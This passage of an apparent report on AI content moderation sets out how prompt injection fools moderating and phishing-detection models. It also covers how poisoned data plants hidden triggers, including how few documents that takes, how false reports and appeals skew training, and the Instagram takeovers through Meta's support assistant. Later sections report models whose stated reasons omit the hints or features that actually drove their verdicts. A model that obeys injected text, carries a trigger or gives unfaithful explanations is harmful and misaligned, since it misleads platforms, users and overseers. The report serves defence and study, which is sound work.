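| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
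| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |

These failures include refusals and unreadable replies as well as wrong verdicts. A refusal or unreadable reply would let a page through only if the platform treats a missing verdict as a pass. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Social media posts also have fewer places to hide a message than web pages do. Messages in parts of the page's code that visitors never see generally worked better than faint text on the page, and an ordinary caption has no such hidden part.

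The most effective messages claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as education or research. With the basic prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Such a claim is more like false evidence than an instruction, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still believe it. On a social platform, the equivalent is a drug advertisement that describes itself as safety advice. Many policies allow safety advice, so the model can't simply ignore the description.

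Attacks on models doing other tasks also had high success rates. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attacked five models that were judging other text. Its strongest attack, which searches for wording that works, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one model reviewing academic papers produced the result the attacker wanted 3% of the time without an attack and every time with one. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a success rate of 65.1% over 3,000 trials with industrial documents. Attempts to break the output format succeeded 61–71% of the time, depending on the task, so unreadable replies are a practical concern in addition to wrong ones.

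All of these rates come from laboratories, and none of the tests used social media posts.

### Attempts on live services

Attackers have started to aim injections at working moderation systems. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military" glasses at a fake discount. Hidden instructions on the page told an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. The page's code included 24 separate attempts, apparently so that at least one would work. Unit 42 reported the page in December 2025 and believed it was the first detection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in actual use.

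Injections of all kinds are still rare on the open web. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Many had nothing to do with moderation, such as those meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to influence hiring software. In 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. This is far below the rates Koide and colleagues reported for phishing pages, partly because they counted every missing verdict as a success and wrote their messages for one specific task.

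It is unclear how often people hide instructions to AI models in social media posts. Google has searched for these prompt injections by looking for common phrases, having its Gemini model classify the suspicious passages, and checking the results by hand. The search covered 2–3 billion pages a month, including forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A large platform could run the same kind of search on its own posts.

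### Poisoned examples and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to the data a model learns from. Attackers often do this to plant a hidden trigger, a word or other feature that makes the model misbehave only when it appears. For example, a drug ring could try to teach a moderation model that posts containing a certain odd phrase are always safe. The model would moderate other posts normally, and ordinary accuracy tests would not detect the problem because none of the test posts contains the phrase.

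*BackdoorLLM* (2024) measures the effect of a backdoor trigger in a task close to moderation, judging whether a text is positive or negative. The poisoned models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 50–58% of the time without the trigger and often nearly 100% of the time with it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage, which would be hard for a model trained on billions of documents. *BadJudge* (2025), for example, poisoned 10% of the training examples for a model that grades text.

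They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model, which trained on about 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was:

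250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

This is the best recent estimate of how much poisoned data an attack needs, but it applies to a simple behaviour. Nobody knows whether a subtler behaviour, such as approving a particular group's drug advertisements, would take more examples. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues measured the effect before the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and earlier studies disagree about how well triggers keep working after that training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German.

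Fine-tuning is probably the easier target for someone who wants to influence one platform's moderating model, since the platform may draw its training examples from its own users' posts. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. A platform therefore can't rely on a large volume of honest decisions to cancel out the effect of a small number of planted ones.

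### False reports and appeals

Attackers can influence a platform's training data without access to its files. If the platform trains its model on user reports, a group can repeatedly report lawful posts on a subject until the model treats that subject as a violation. Appeals can also make the model more lenient. A seller who persuades reviewers on appeal that his posts are harmless creates examples labelled "safe", and the next version of the model may learn from them.

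The damage from false user reports depends on who decides the training labels. Suppose a group files 1,000 false reports. If the platform treats each report as a label, it adds 1,000 wrong examples to the training data. If reviewers check the reports first and wrongly uphold 5%, it adds 50. Even 50 could matter if they all concern the same narrow subject, because the model would learn the same mistake from each one. Random errors by tired moderators, by contrast, tend to cancel out.

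Experiments that measure how false reports affect retraining seem to be lacking, but a closely related experiment tested false feedback at the moment of decision. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether posts were hateful, then decide again after seeing a fabricated reviewer comment that argued for the wrong answer. The posts and the original instructions stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on one collection of social media posts, with the most damaging of four comment styles for each model.

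| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after false feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 22% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were about equally accurate before they received false reviewer feedback, but Gemini then lost twice as much accuracy, so a model's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists such feedback. Most models were more easily misled into flagging harmless posts than into clearing hateful ones. Gemma's accuracy on harmless posts fell from 91% to 30%, while its accuracy on hateful posts fell only from 65% to 60%. On a platform that uses such a model, a dishonest reviewer could get harmless posts removed more easily than keep hateful ones up. Because the false comments were presented as reviewer feedback, they may have carried more weight than a user's own appeal would.

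Instructing the models to disregard the feedback and judge again raised Qwen's accuracy from 22% to 44%, but Gemma's by less than three percentage points. When a second comment defending the correct answer preceded the false one, both models labelled almost everything hateful. This corrected the verdicts on hateful posts but left most harmless ones wrongly flagged. It is safer for the second judge, human or model, to decide before seeing the argument.

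### Many services, one open model

Many services that moderate content may end up running the same open-weight model, because it is free to download and they can adapt it to their own rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes OpenAI's work on one such model with ROOST, an organisation for open safety tools that set up a community around these models. The trade publication TechInformed reports early feedback on the model from the chat platform Discord and the moderation company SafetyKit, among others, but this doesn't establish that either uses it to moderate its users.

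A hidden trigger in a downloadable moderation model could pass to every service that builds on it. An attacker could plant one by poisoning the original training data or by publishing an altered copy under a similar name. A service can avoid altered copies by downloading the official file and verifying its digital fingerprint, but this check can't detect a trigger that was in the original model. Fine-tuning the model on the service's own cases may weaken a trigger without removing it. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard contains a trigger, but few services that adopt such a model could check for themselves.

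As with reworded posts, an attacker can test prompt injections on a private copy of the model, then use the most effective one against every service that runs it. Choosing a different model gives only partial protection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that 50.5–62.6% of attacks on LLM judges carried over from one open model to another.

Moderation training doesn't necessarily make a model better at resisting injections. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which a user tries to make the model output a phrase that the system message forbids. The two moderation models scored 0.73 and 0.51, where higher is better, while the general models they came from scored 0.78 and 0.64. OpenAI considers this less important for models that end users don't chat with, but users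 can still reach a moderation model through the posts they write.

The developer can correct a flaw in a shared model, but each service that runs its own copy still has to install the correction.

### Separating instructions from posts

The defence that Koide and colleagues propose starts by marking where untrusted content begins and ends, using identifiers that an attacker can't predict. The prompt tells the model to treat everything inside the marks as evidence and to ignore any instructions there. The system can also look up a brand's genuine web addresses, and it checks whether the model's reply has the required format. These are the results for the full set of measures, with false alarms measured on 250 legitimate websites:

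| Model | Attacks that succeed, imitation pages | Attacks that succeed, real pages | False alarms, basic prompt | False alarms, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 26.1% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.7% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defences worked well with GPT-5, although attacks still succeeded on about one real page in eleven. Llama 4 remained easy to attack, and Gemma 3 started to flag a quarter of legitimate sites. A platform therefore needs to test the defences on its own model and count wrongful removals as well as successful attacks. A social platform may also get somewhat worse results, because a list of genuine addresses cannot show whether a photo of pills is an advertisement.

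Khodayari and colleagues also found that models followed hidden instructions less often when the input kept the structure of a web page than when it was plain text. A moderation system can apply this by keeping the caption, bio and comments in separate labelled fields. This takes almost no extra work and makes clear which words came from someone other than the post's author.

Another approach is to train the model to rank its instructions by source. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models to prioritize the system message, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, but they still got the test scores reported above. This training may help, but a platform shouldn't rely on it alone.

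### Fixed labels and a second model

Restricting the model to a few permitted labels prevents it from producing long replies or inventing new formats. The software can also skip the written reply and compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no", as TikTok's system does. If the model writes a reply, the software should check the format and send anything unreadable to a person. In some of the phishing tests, the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing even though its formatted answer was corrupted, so a person could have caught the attack. Human reviewers would need enough capacity to handle these cases, since an attacker could try to flood their queue.

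Restricting a model to fixed labels can't stop an attack that makes it choose the wrong label. Lu and colleagues asked the model only for "hateful" or "normal", and false feedback still reversed many of its classifications.

A second model can catch some of these errors, but it helps less if it receives the same input. If attacks transfer as often as they do between LLM judges, a second open model would stop only about 37–50% of the attacks that fool the first. It could do better if it saw only what other users see, such as the caption and the picture. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of web pages that browsers don't display, so such a model would never receive them.

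Koide and colleagues tested components of existing phishing detectors that work from a screenshot alone, using 40 pages with faint text added. When the task was to decide whether a page asked for login details, the attacks succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5, 25% against Llama 4, 7.5% against Grok 4 Fast and 2.5% against Gemma 3. Most of these rates are well below those for whole pages, but the task and the messages also differed. The tests also suggest that models better at recognizing visual detail are easier to attack this way, because they can read text too faint for people to notice.

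The second model would also lose useful context, such as the seller's bio and earlier posts. A platform can therefore give one model everything and another only the visible post, and have a person review the cases where their decisions differ.

### Checking the training data

The simplest check is to search new training examples for unusual phrases that always come with the same label. This can find crude triggers, but others can be much harder to spot. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes triggers based on a date, a writing style and a person. For the person trigger, the poisoned examples refer to Joe Biden in various ways but never by name, and his name later sets off the behaviour. A search of the training data for "Joe Biden" would therefore find nothing. Souly and colleagues also cite work showing that an attacker can teach a model a response without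 including it anywhere in the training text.

Platforms can make poisoning harder by controlling where training examples come from. They can limit how many examples any group of connected accounts contributes, and have trusted reviewers label reported or appealed posts without seeing who complained or why. If a few hundred examples are enough for training, as they often are for Meta, each one may have more influence, but a person can read all of them.

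Regression tests are as useful for retrained models as for edited prompts, especially if they include recent posts. If changed verdicts cluster around one subject or group of accounts, that would be a reason to inspect the new training examples. These tests are better at detecting the effects of false reports than at finding a hidden trigger, which doesn't affect verdicts until someone posts it. Daily retraining, as at Kuaishou, leaves little time for such checks, so a platform that retrains this often should keep an earlier version ready to restore.

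## Abuse by machine-generated posts, false reports and manipulated support assistants

Besides disguising posts or attacking the moderating model, abusers can use foundation models to produce new prohibited images and plausible complaints with little effort. Platforms have also begun to connect these models to tools that control users' accounts, and attackers exploited this connection on Instagram in 2026.

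### New images and the limits of hash matching

Hash matching works well against child sexual abuse material because offenders share the same files for years. In the United States, companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

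PhotoDNA, a Microsoft system that Facebook and Reddit use, still matches a known image after someone has resized it, cropped it or adjusted its colours (*CaseLinker*, 2026). But the list of known files grows only when people find and judge new ones. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC offers to companies. At the end of 2025, that list had more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

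A newly generated image has no earlier copy for hash matching to find. An offender with an image generator can make a different picture for every post, so each hash that analysts add may block a picture the offender never meant to reuse.

Hash matching still helps once a generated image starts to circulate. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for abuse imagery, adds AI-generated images to its hash list when they are realistic enough to count as photographs under UK law. People can also use NCMEC's Take It Down service to have participating platforms look for sexual images of them as minors, real or generated, but only if they know the images exist. The service received more than 130,000 requests covering 273,000 images and videos in 2025.

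### How much AI-generated abuse imagery hotlines find

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 449,298 abuse images for 2025, of which 4,586, or about 1%, were AI-generated. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) shows the count of AI-generated abuse videos rising from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That comparison uses a slightly lower 2025 total of 4,512 AI-generated images.

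The increase is steep, but the IWF's totals are a poor measure of how much of this material exists. The IWF actively searches for abuse imagery, so its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. The analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, and offenders can strip the metadata. The IWF therefore thinks it may have counted some generated images as photographs. It also can't see what offenders make on their own computers and exchange over encrypted networks.

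The American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from one company. The numbers in the table are approximate minimums.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data | 1,100,000 |
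| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| An AI link, with too little information to say more | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing a prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Other companies' reports of abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

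About 182,000 of these 1.5 million reports, roughly an eighth, concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. The total therefore greatly overstates how much material offenders generated.

A second risk is that automated detection can produce more reports than anyone can use. Amazon's reports, for example, contained no information about an offender or a victim that investigators could act on. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

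Large volumes of generated material can also delay the rescue of children. The IWF warns that such material could overwhelm hotlines and police, because investigators have to work out whether an image shows a real child in danger. Some images are only partly generated, since offenders use AI to alter photographs of real victims. Children are also reporting more sexual images that they believe someone faked. A British service for minors received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

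### Why detectors for new images are hard to test

A classifier can flag an image that nobody has seen before, and platforms use one from the nonprofit Thorn to do this. A foundation model could in principle do the same, but outsiders can't easily check how well either works on abuse imagery.

Testing models on abuse imagery is difficult mainly for legal reasons. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that AI developers are generally not allowed to possess such imagery or train on it, and that generating it is illegal in the United States, even for a test. There is also no standard test set. Researchers therefore can't run an open comparison like the one on Bluesky's posts, in which anyone can count a model's misses and false alarms.

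Some partial solutions exist. Companies can sometimes keep embeddings (numerical summaries of images) of abuse material they detected on their own platforms, and train a detector on them. Hotlines can give outside developers limited, secure access to real material. Police can legally test detectors and image generators, but Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or expertise. Small platforms will still often have to rely on the supplier's own figures.

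Image generators can also make disguises. In *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), six moderation classifiers mostly missed hateful messages hidden in AI-generated scenes.

### Marks that show where an image came from

If image generators marked everything they made, a platform could recognise a new picture as AI-generated without needing an earlier copy. The two main methods are C2PA, an open standard for attaching metadata about a file's origin and edits, and watermarking, which puts a signal into the image itself. A watermark can survive when someone strips the metadata.

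Investigators could use a mark that identifies machine-generated images to decide which images to examine first, although a marked image may still be an altered photograph of a real child. The mark doesn't show whether an image breaks a platform's rules, because a harmless machine-generated landscape would carry the same one.

Companies seldom label material as AI-generated when they report it to NCMEC, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos reported between 2023 and 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the reports marked only about 11,000.

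Marks are also weakest against the most determined offenders. The IWF reports that offenders prefer open-source models that run on their own computers, where nobody can enforce a marking rule. Some of their forums ban people who try to use commercial online models, because the activity might be traceable. These offenders therefore avoid the companies best placed to mark their images, and for now a platform can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. Kale and colleagues call for research on open models that stop working properly if someone tries to train the watermark out of them, and on marks that show which part of an image someone has edited.

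### Accounts run by language models

One person can also use a language model to run many accounts that seem to belong to different people. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer documented an early case in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted suspicious websites, replied to one another and appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Some had revealed this by posting the chatbot's standard refusals. Tools for detecting AI-written text failed to distinguish these accounts from human ones, but the way they interacted made them stand out as a group.

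The researchers found this network because its operators were careless, so the case shows that such networks exist but not how common they are. Models have improved greatly since then, and a more careful operator would filter out the refusals.

Platforms should probably look at how accounts behave together as well as at what they post, because an operator can easily ask a model for a thousand differently worded comments but needs more work to give the accounts posting them separate devices, histories and circles of friends. Meta reports that its newer AI systems find more accounts that impersonate celebrities, and that user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. The fall is encouraging, but users don't report impostors they fail to recognise.

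Behavioural signals can also make lawful activity look suspicious. Fans of a band or members of a protest movement may all join a platform in the same week, post about the same subject and share each other's messages. The platform can reduce the harm by slowing such accounts or asking them for further verification before suspending them.

### False reports and appeals in bulk

People organised false reports before they had language models to write them. In December 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds or thousands of complaints against government critics to get their accounts taken down.

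A language model could make such a campaign harder to recognise. A platform can group together a thousand copies of the same complaint, but a model can write a thousand different complaints, each of which cites a rule and describes a believable harm. AI agents could eventually file them as well. Meta's support assistant already accepts reports of scams, impersonation and other content, which makes reporting easier for honest users but might also make it easier for an automated campaign.

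This is still mostly a prediction. Campaigns by people and language models' ability to write persuasive text are both well documented, but there is little evidence of large campaigns that combine the two. Hotline statistics don't show whether AI wrote any of the unconfirmed reports, which presumably include many honest mistakes. In IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, analysts confirmed 311,610 of 451,210 reports, or 69%. A German hotline confirmed violations in 74% of its 28,598 reports, according to heise online's *Youth Protection 2025*.

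These rates do give a sense of what a flood of false reports would do. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports a day, of which 700 are justified, and its staff can check all of them. Someone then adds 4,000 generated reports a day that look just as plausible. The staff can check only one report in five, so on average they reach:

700 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 140 justified reports

The other 560 go unread, even if the reviewers reject every false report. An attacker can therefore protect rule-breaking posts by keeping the reviewers busy.

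A model moderator can read far more reports than people can, which reduces the problem of false reports. But false reports can also mislead a model, so a report should only prompt a review, and the model should judge the post before it reads the complaint. A thousand complaints about one post then lead to one review, and their number doesn't count against the post. This works for nudity or a drug advertisement, but less well for harassment, where a message may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what happened between the two people.

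Platforms can also limit how many reports an account can file in a day, or give less weight to reports from accounts whose past reports were usually wrong. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit, and strict limits would hurt people who have a lot of real abuse to report.

Platforms can also give priority to reporters who have earned it. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, organisations can become "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must handle first. Fourteen hotlines in the international network INHOPE had this status in early 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends* (2026). Hungary's hotline says in NMHH's *Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025* (2025) that platforms gave its reports greater priority because of its status.

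Ranking reports by the sender's record makes people without a good record wait longer. Of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025, only about 5,700 came directly from victims. Such a ranking would put most of those victims near the back, because a victim usually has no record. Platforms need a separate route for people who report images of themselves.

Appeals are easier to limit than reports because each one contests an existing decision, so a platform can allow each person involved one appeal per decision. But a spammer with thousands of banned accounts could still file thousands of well-written appeals. Under the Digital Services Act, people who reported a post can also contest the platform's decision on it, so a campaign of false reports could continue through appeals. Honest users also use language models to write appeals, especially in a second language, so a platform shouldn't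 reject an appeal just because it looks machine-written.

### The Instagram hijackings of April to June 2026

Meta launched its AI support assistant in March 2026, promising users a solution, "not just a suggestion". The assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to add these functions to Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram.

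Attackers used an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts from about April 17, the date that Meta gave the authorities in Maine. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general, the company calls the tool "High Touch Support" and describes it as a way for locked-out users to regain access. Meta's letter and press accounts together give the following sequence:

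1. The attacker contacted the assistant about someone else's account. Some attackers first used a VPN, which hides a user's real location, to appear to be in the owner's region, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*.
2. The attacker asked the assistant to send a code or a reset link to an email address that he controlled. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reproduces a screenshot of such a request.
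3. The system should have compared this address with the one on the account and rejected the request. Because of a bug, it didn't make the comparison properly, and it sent the link.
4. The attacker used the link to choose a new password.
5. He could then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

According to some early press accounts, the attackers also got past two-factor authentication. Meta's letter contradicts this and is the better source because the company could examine its own records.

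Attackers reportedly took over accounts including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. Criminals reportedly sold some of the accounts. A hijacked account, like a bought one, has a history that could help a dealer pass account-level checks.

Meta discovered the attacks on May 31. The same day, it switched off the tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty process had created. It then made the affected users verify their identity and choose new passwords. According to the filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the attacks affected 20,225 people, and Meta notified them on June 19.

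Meta's letter suggests that this figure is a maximum, although Whittaker describes it as a minimum. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. The real owners may have made some of those resets. Even so, the figure averages about 450 accounts a day over six weeks.

Meta promised to fix the missing check before relaunching the tool, so that the system compares the email address with the account's records before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

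### Was the AI at fault?

Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. This is plausible if "the tool" means the language model and its conversation with the user. The attackers made a request that the assistant was meant to handle, and the software behind it failed to verify the address, so they did not need prompt injection or other clever wording.

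The distinction matters less to the owner of a stolen account, who dealt with a single system that gave the account to a stranger who asked for it. Meta's explanation also leaves open why testing didn't reveal the bug and why nobody noticed it for six weeks. If the system should have rejected every unfamiliar address, an automatic alert could have revealed the problem after the first reset link sent to one.

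Still, Meta's account of the cause points to the right repair, which is to compare two email addresses, a check that gives the same result however a request is phrased. Training the model to refuse more readily would have made the attack less reliable but still possible, because refusals depend on phrasing and an attacker can keep rephrasing the request.

### Keeping identity checks outside the model

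Other platforms therefore need to enforce identity checks in ordinary software, regardless of the model's output. The model can interpret a user's request and pass it on. Separate software then decides whether to grant it, using facts that the conversation can't change, such as the address on file or a code from the owner's phone.

The safest design gives the model fewer choices. Suppose the assistant can call a function that sends a reset link. If the function takes both an account name and an email address, security depends on a later check of the address. If it takes only the account name and looks up the address itself, the assistant cannot send the link anywhere else, and a manipulated model could at worst send the owner an unwanted email.

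Different actions need different checks. The table covers several actions Meta's assistant can take, plus changing an account's email address, a change that some of the Instagram attackers reportedly requested.

| Action | What an impostor could gain | A suitable check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a removal and the options for appeal | Private information about the account | The user is logged in |
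| Report a post or an account | False reports in bulk | A limit on reports per account |
| Change privacy or profile settings | Access to private posts, or a defaced profile | The user is logged in, and the owner gets a notice |
| Send a password reset link | Control of the account | The link goes only to contact details on file |
| Replace the email address | Lasting control of the account | A second proof of identity, a delay and a notice to the old address |

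Narrow permissions limit the damage when a check fails. An assistant that can explain a removal but can't change passwords could not have given away any Instagram accounts, however badly it was programmed. But each permission the platform withholds makes the assistant less useful, and Meta introduced its assistant partly because people had trouble getting help at all.

The hardest cases involve users who really have lost their accounts. A thief who takes over an account may change the address on file, and a strict rule that sends links only to that address would then lock the owner out for good. A platform can offer a slower route, such as backup codes, a check of identity documents, or a return to an older address after a waiting period during which either party can object. A trained employee can decide disputed cases, but impostors also fool human support staff. The employee should therefore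 have to pass the same software checks before changing who controls an account.

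## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A model used for content moderation can write a reason for every decision. The reason may go to the user whose post was removed, a reviewer deciding an appeal, or an engineer tracing an error. All of them are likely to read it as an account of how the model reached its decision.

A language model generates its stated reasons one token at a time, and nothing ensures that they describe the computation that produced its moderation decision. Reasons given after the decision cannot have influenced it, while reasoning written before the decision can influence it but may still leave out a factor that mattered more.

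### Testing a stated reason

An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches what determined the verdict, and an unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure two quantities for each feature of the input: how much the model's answers shift when only that feature changes, and how often the model's explanations imply that the feature mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, from −1 to 1.

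To illustrate the problem, researchers had GPT-3.5, an old model, choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

A platform can test its own moderation model in the same way, by changing a feature of the post that appears in the stated reason, changing one that doesn't, and deleting the cited rule from the prompt. Suppose a user posts a photo of a weekly pill box with the caption "Mum's tablets sorted for the week. Message me if you want the pharmacy's number." The user's bio includes "Born in Colombia". The model removes the post under the ban on drug sales, and its stated reason is that the post invites people to message the author about buying drugs. An engineer runs several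 versions of the prompt 20 times each, because the same prompt can produce different verdicts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Removals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original post | 19 |
| Invitation to message deleted (the stated reason) | 18 |
| "Colombia" changed to "Canada" (not mentioned in the reason) | 2 |
| Both changes together | 1 |
| Ban on drug sales deleted from the prompt | 17 |
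| "Week" changed to "fortnight" (a control) | 19 |

The invitation made almost no difference. The model still removed the post when the invitation was missing, and usually kept the post when the invitation remained but the birthplace changed. The birthplace determined the verdict, so the model's explanation is unfaithful. Deleting the rule also had little effect, which suggests that the model learned the ban in training, much as the models in the alignment-inertia experiments kept their earlier leanings under a new policy.

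Real results can be harder to interpret. If a post has two features and either is enough for removal, deleting one changes nothing, even though it was a real reason for the verdict. The engineer should therefore also change features together. Deleting a rule may also leave the verdict unchanged because another rule covers the same post.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models give unreliable answers when asked what would have changed their verdict. To check an answer, an engineer has to edit the post accordingly and submit it in a new conversation, since the earlier verdict could otherwise influence the second.

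### How often reasoning models omit what influenced them

Researchers documented the problem before today's reasoning models existed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model whose written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied greatly between tasks.

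In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one. Young then checked how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

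Keyword searches found that models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of the working notes but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a platform that shows reviewers only a brief reason may be discarding the more informative text.

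These rates also depend on how researchers score the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three scoring methods on the same 10,276 cases. The table shows the share of cases rated faithful under each method.

| | Keyword search | Keywords, then three LLM judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints presented as someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
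| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the second method and seventh under the third. A supplier's claim that its model is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier explains the scoring. The gap is widest for hints presented as someone's opinion. Models often mention such an opinion without stating that they followed it. The same could happen with the false reviewer feedback that misled hate-speech models.

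The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The researchers had five models predict another model's answers, with and without its explanation, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

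Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If seeing a model's explanation raises the accuracy of predictions about its answers from 70% to 79%, the explanation eliminates 0.09 / 0.30 = 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, this reduction was between 11% and 37% on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations draw on some knowledge of the model's own workings.

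But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

None of these experiments involved moderation. They show that explanations from recent models contain real information about how the models decide, but that a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it is misleading.

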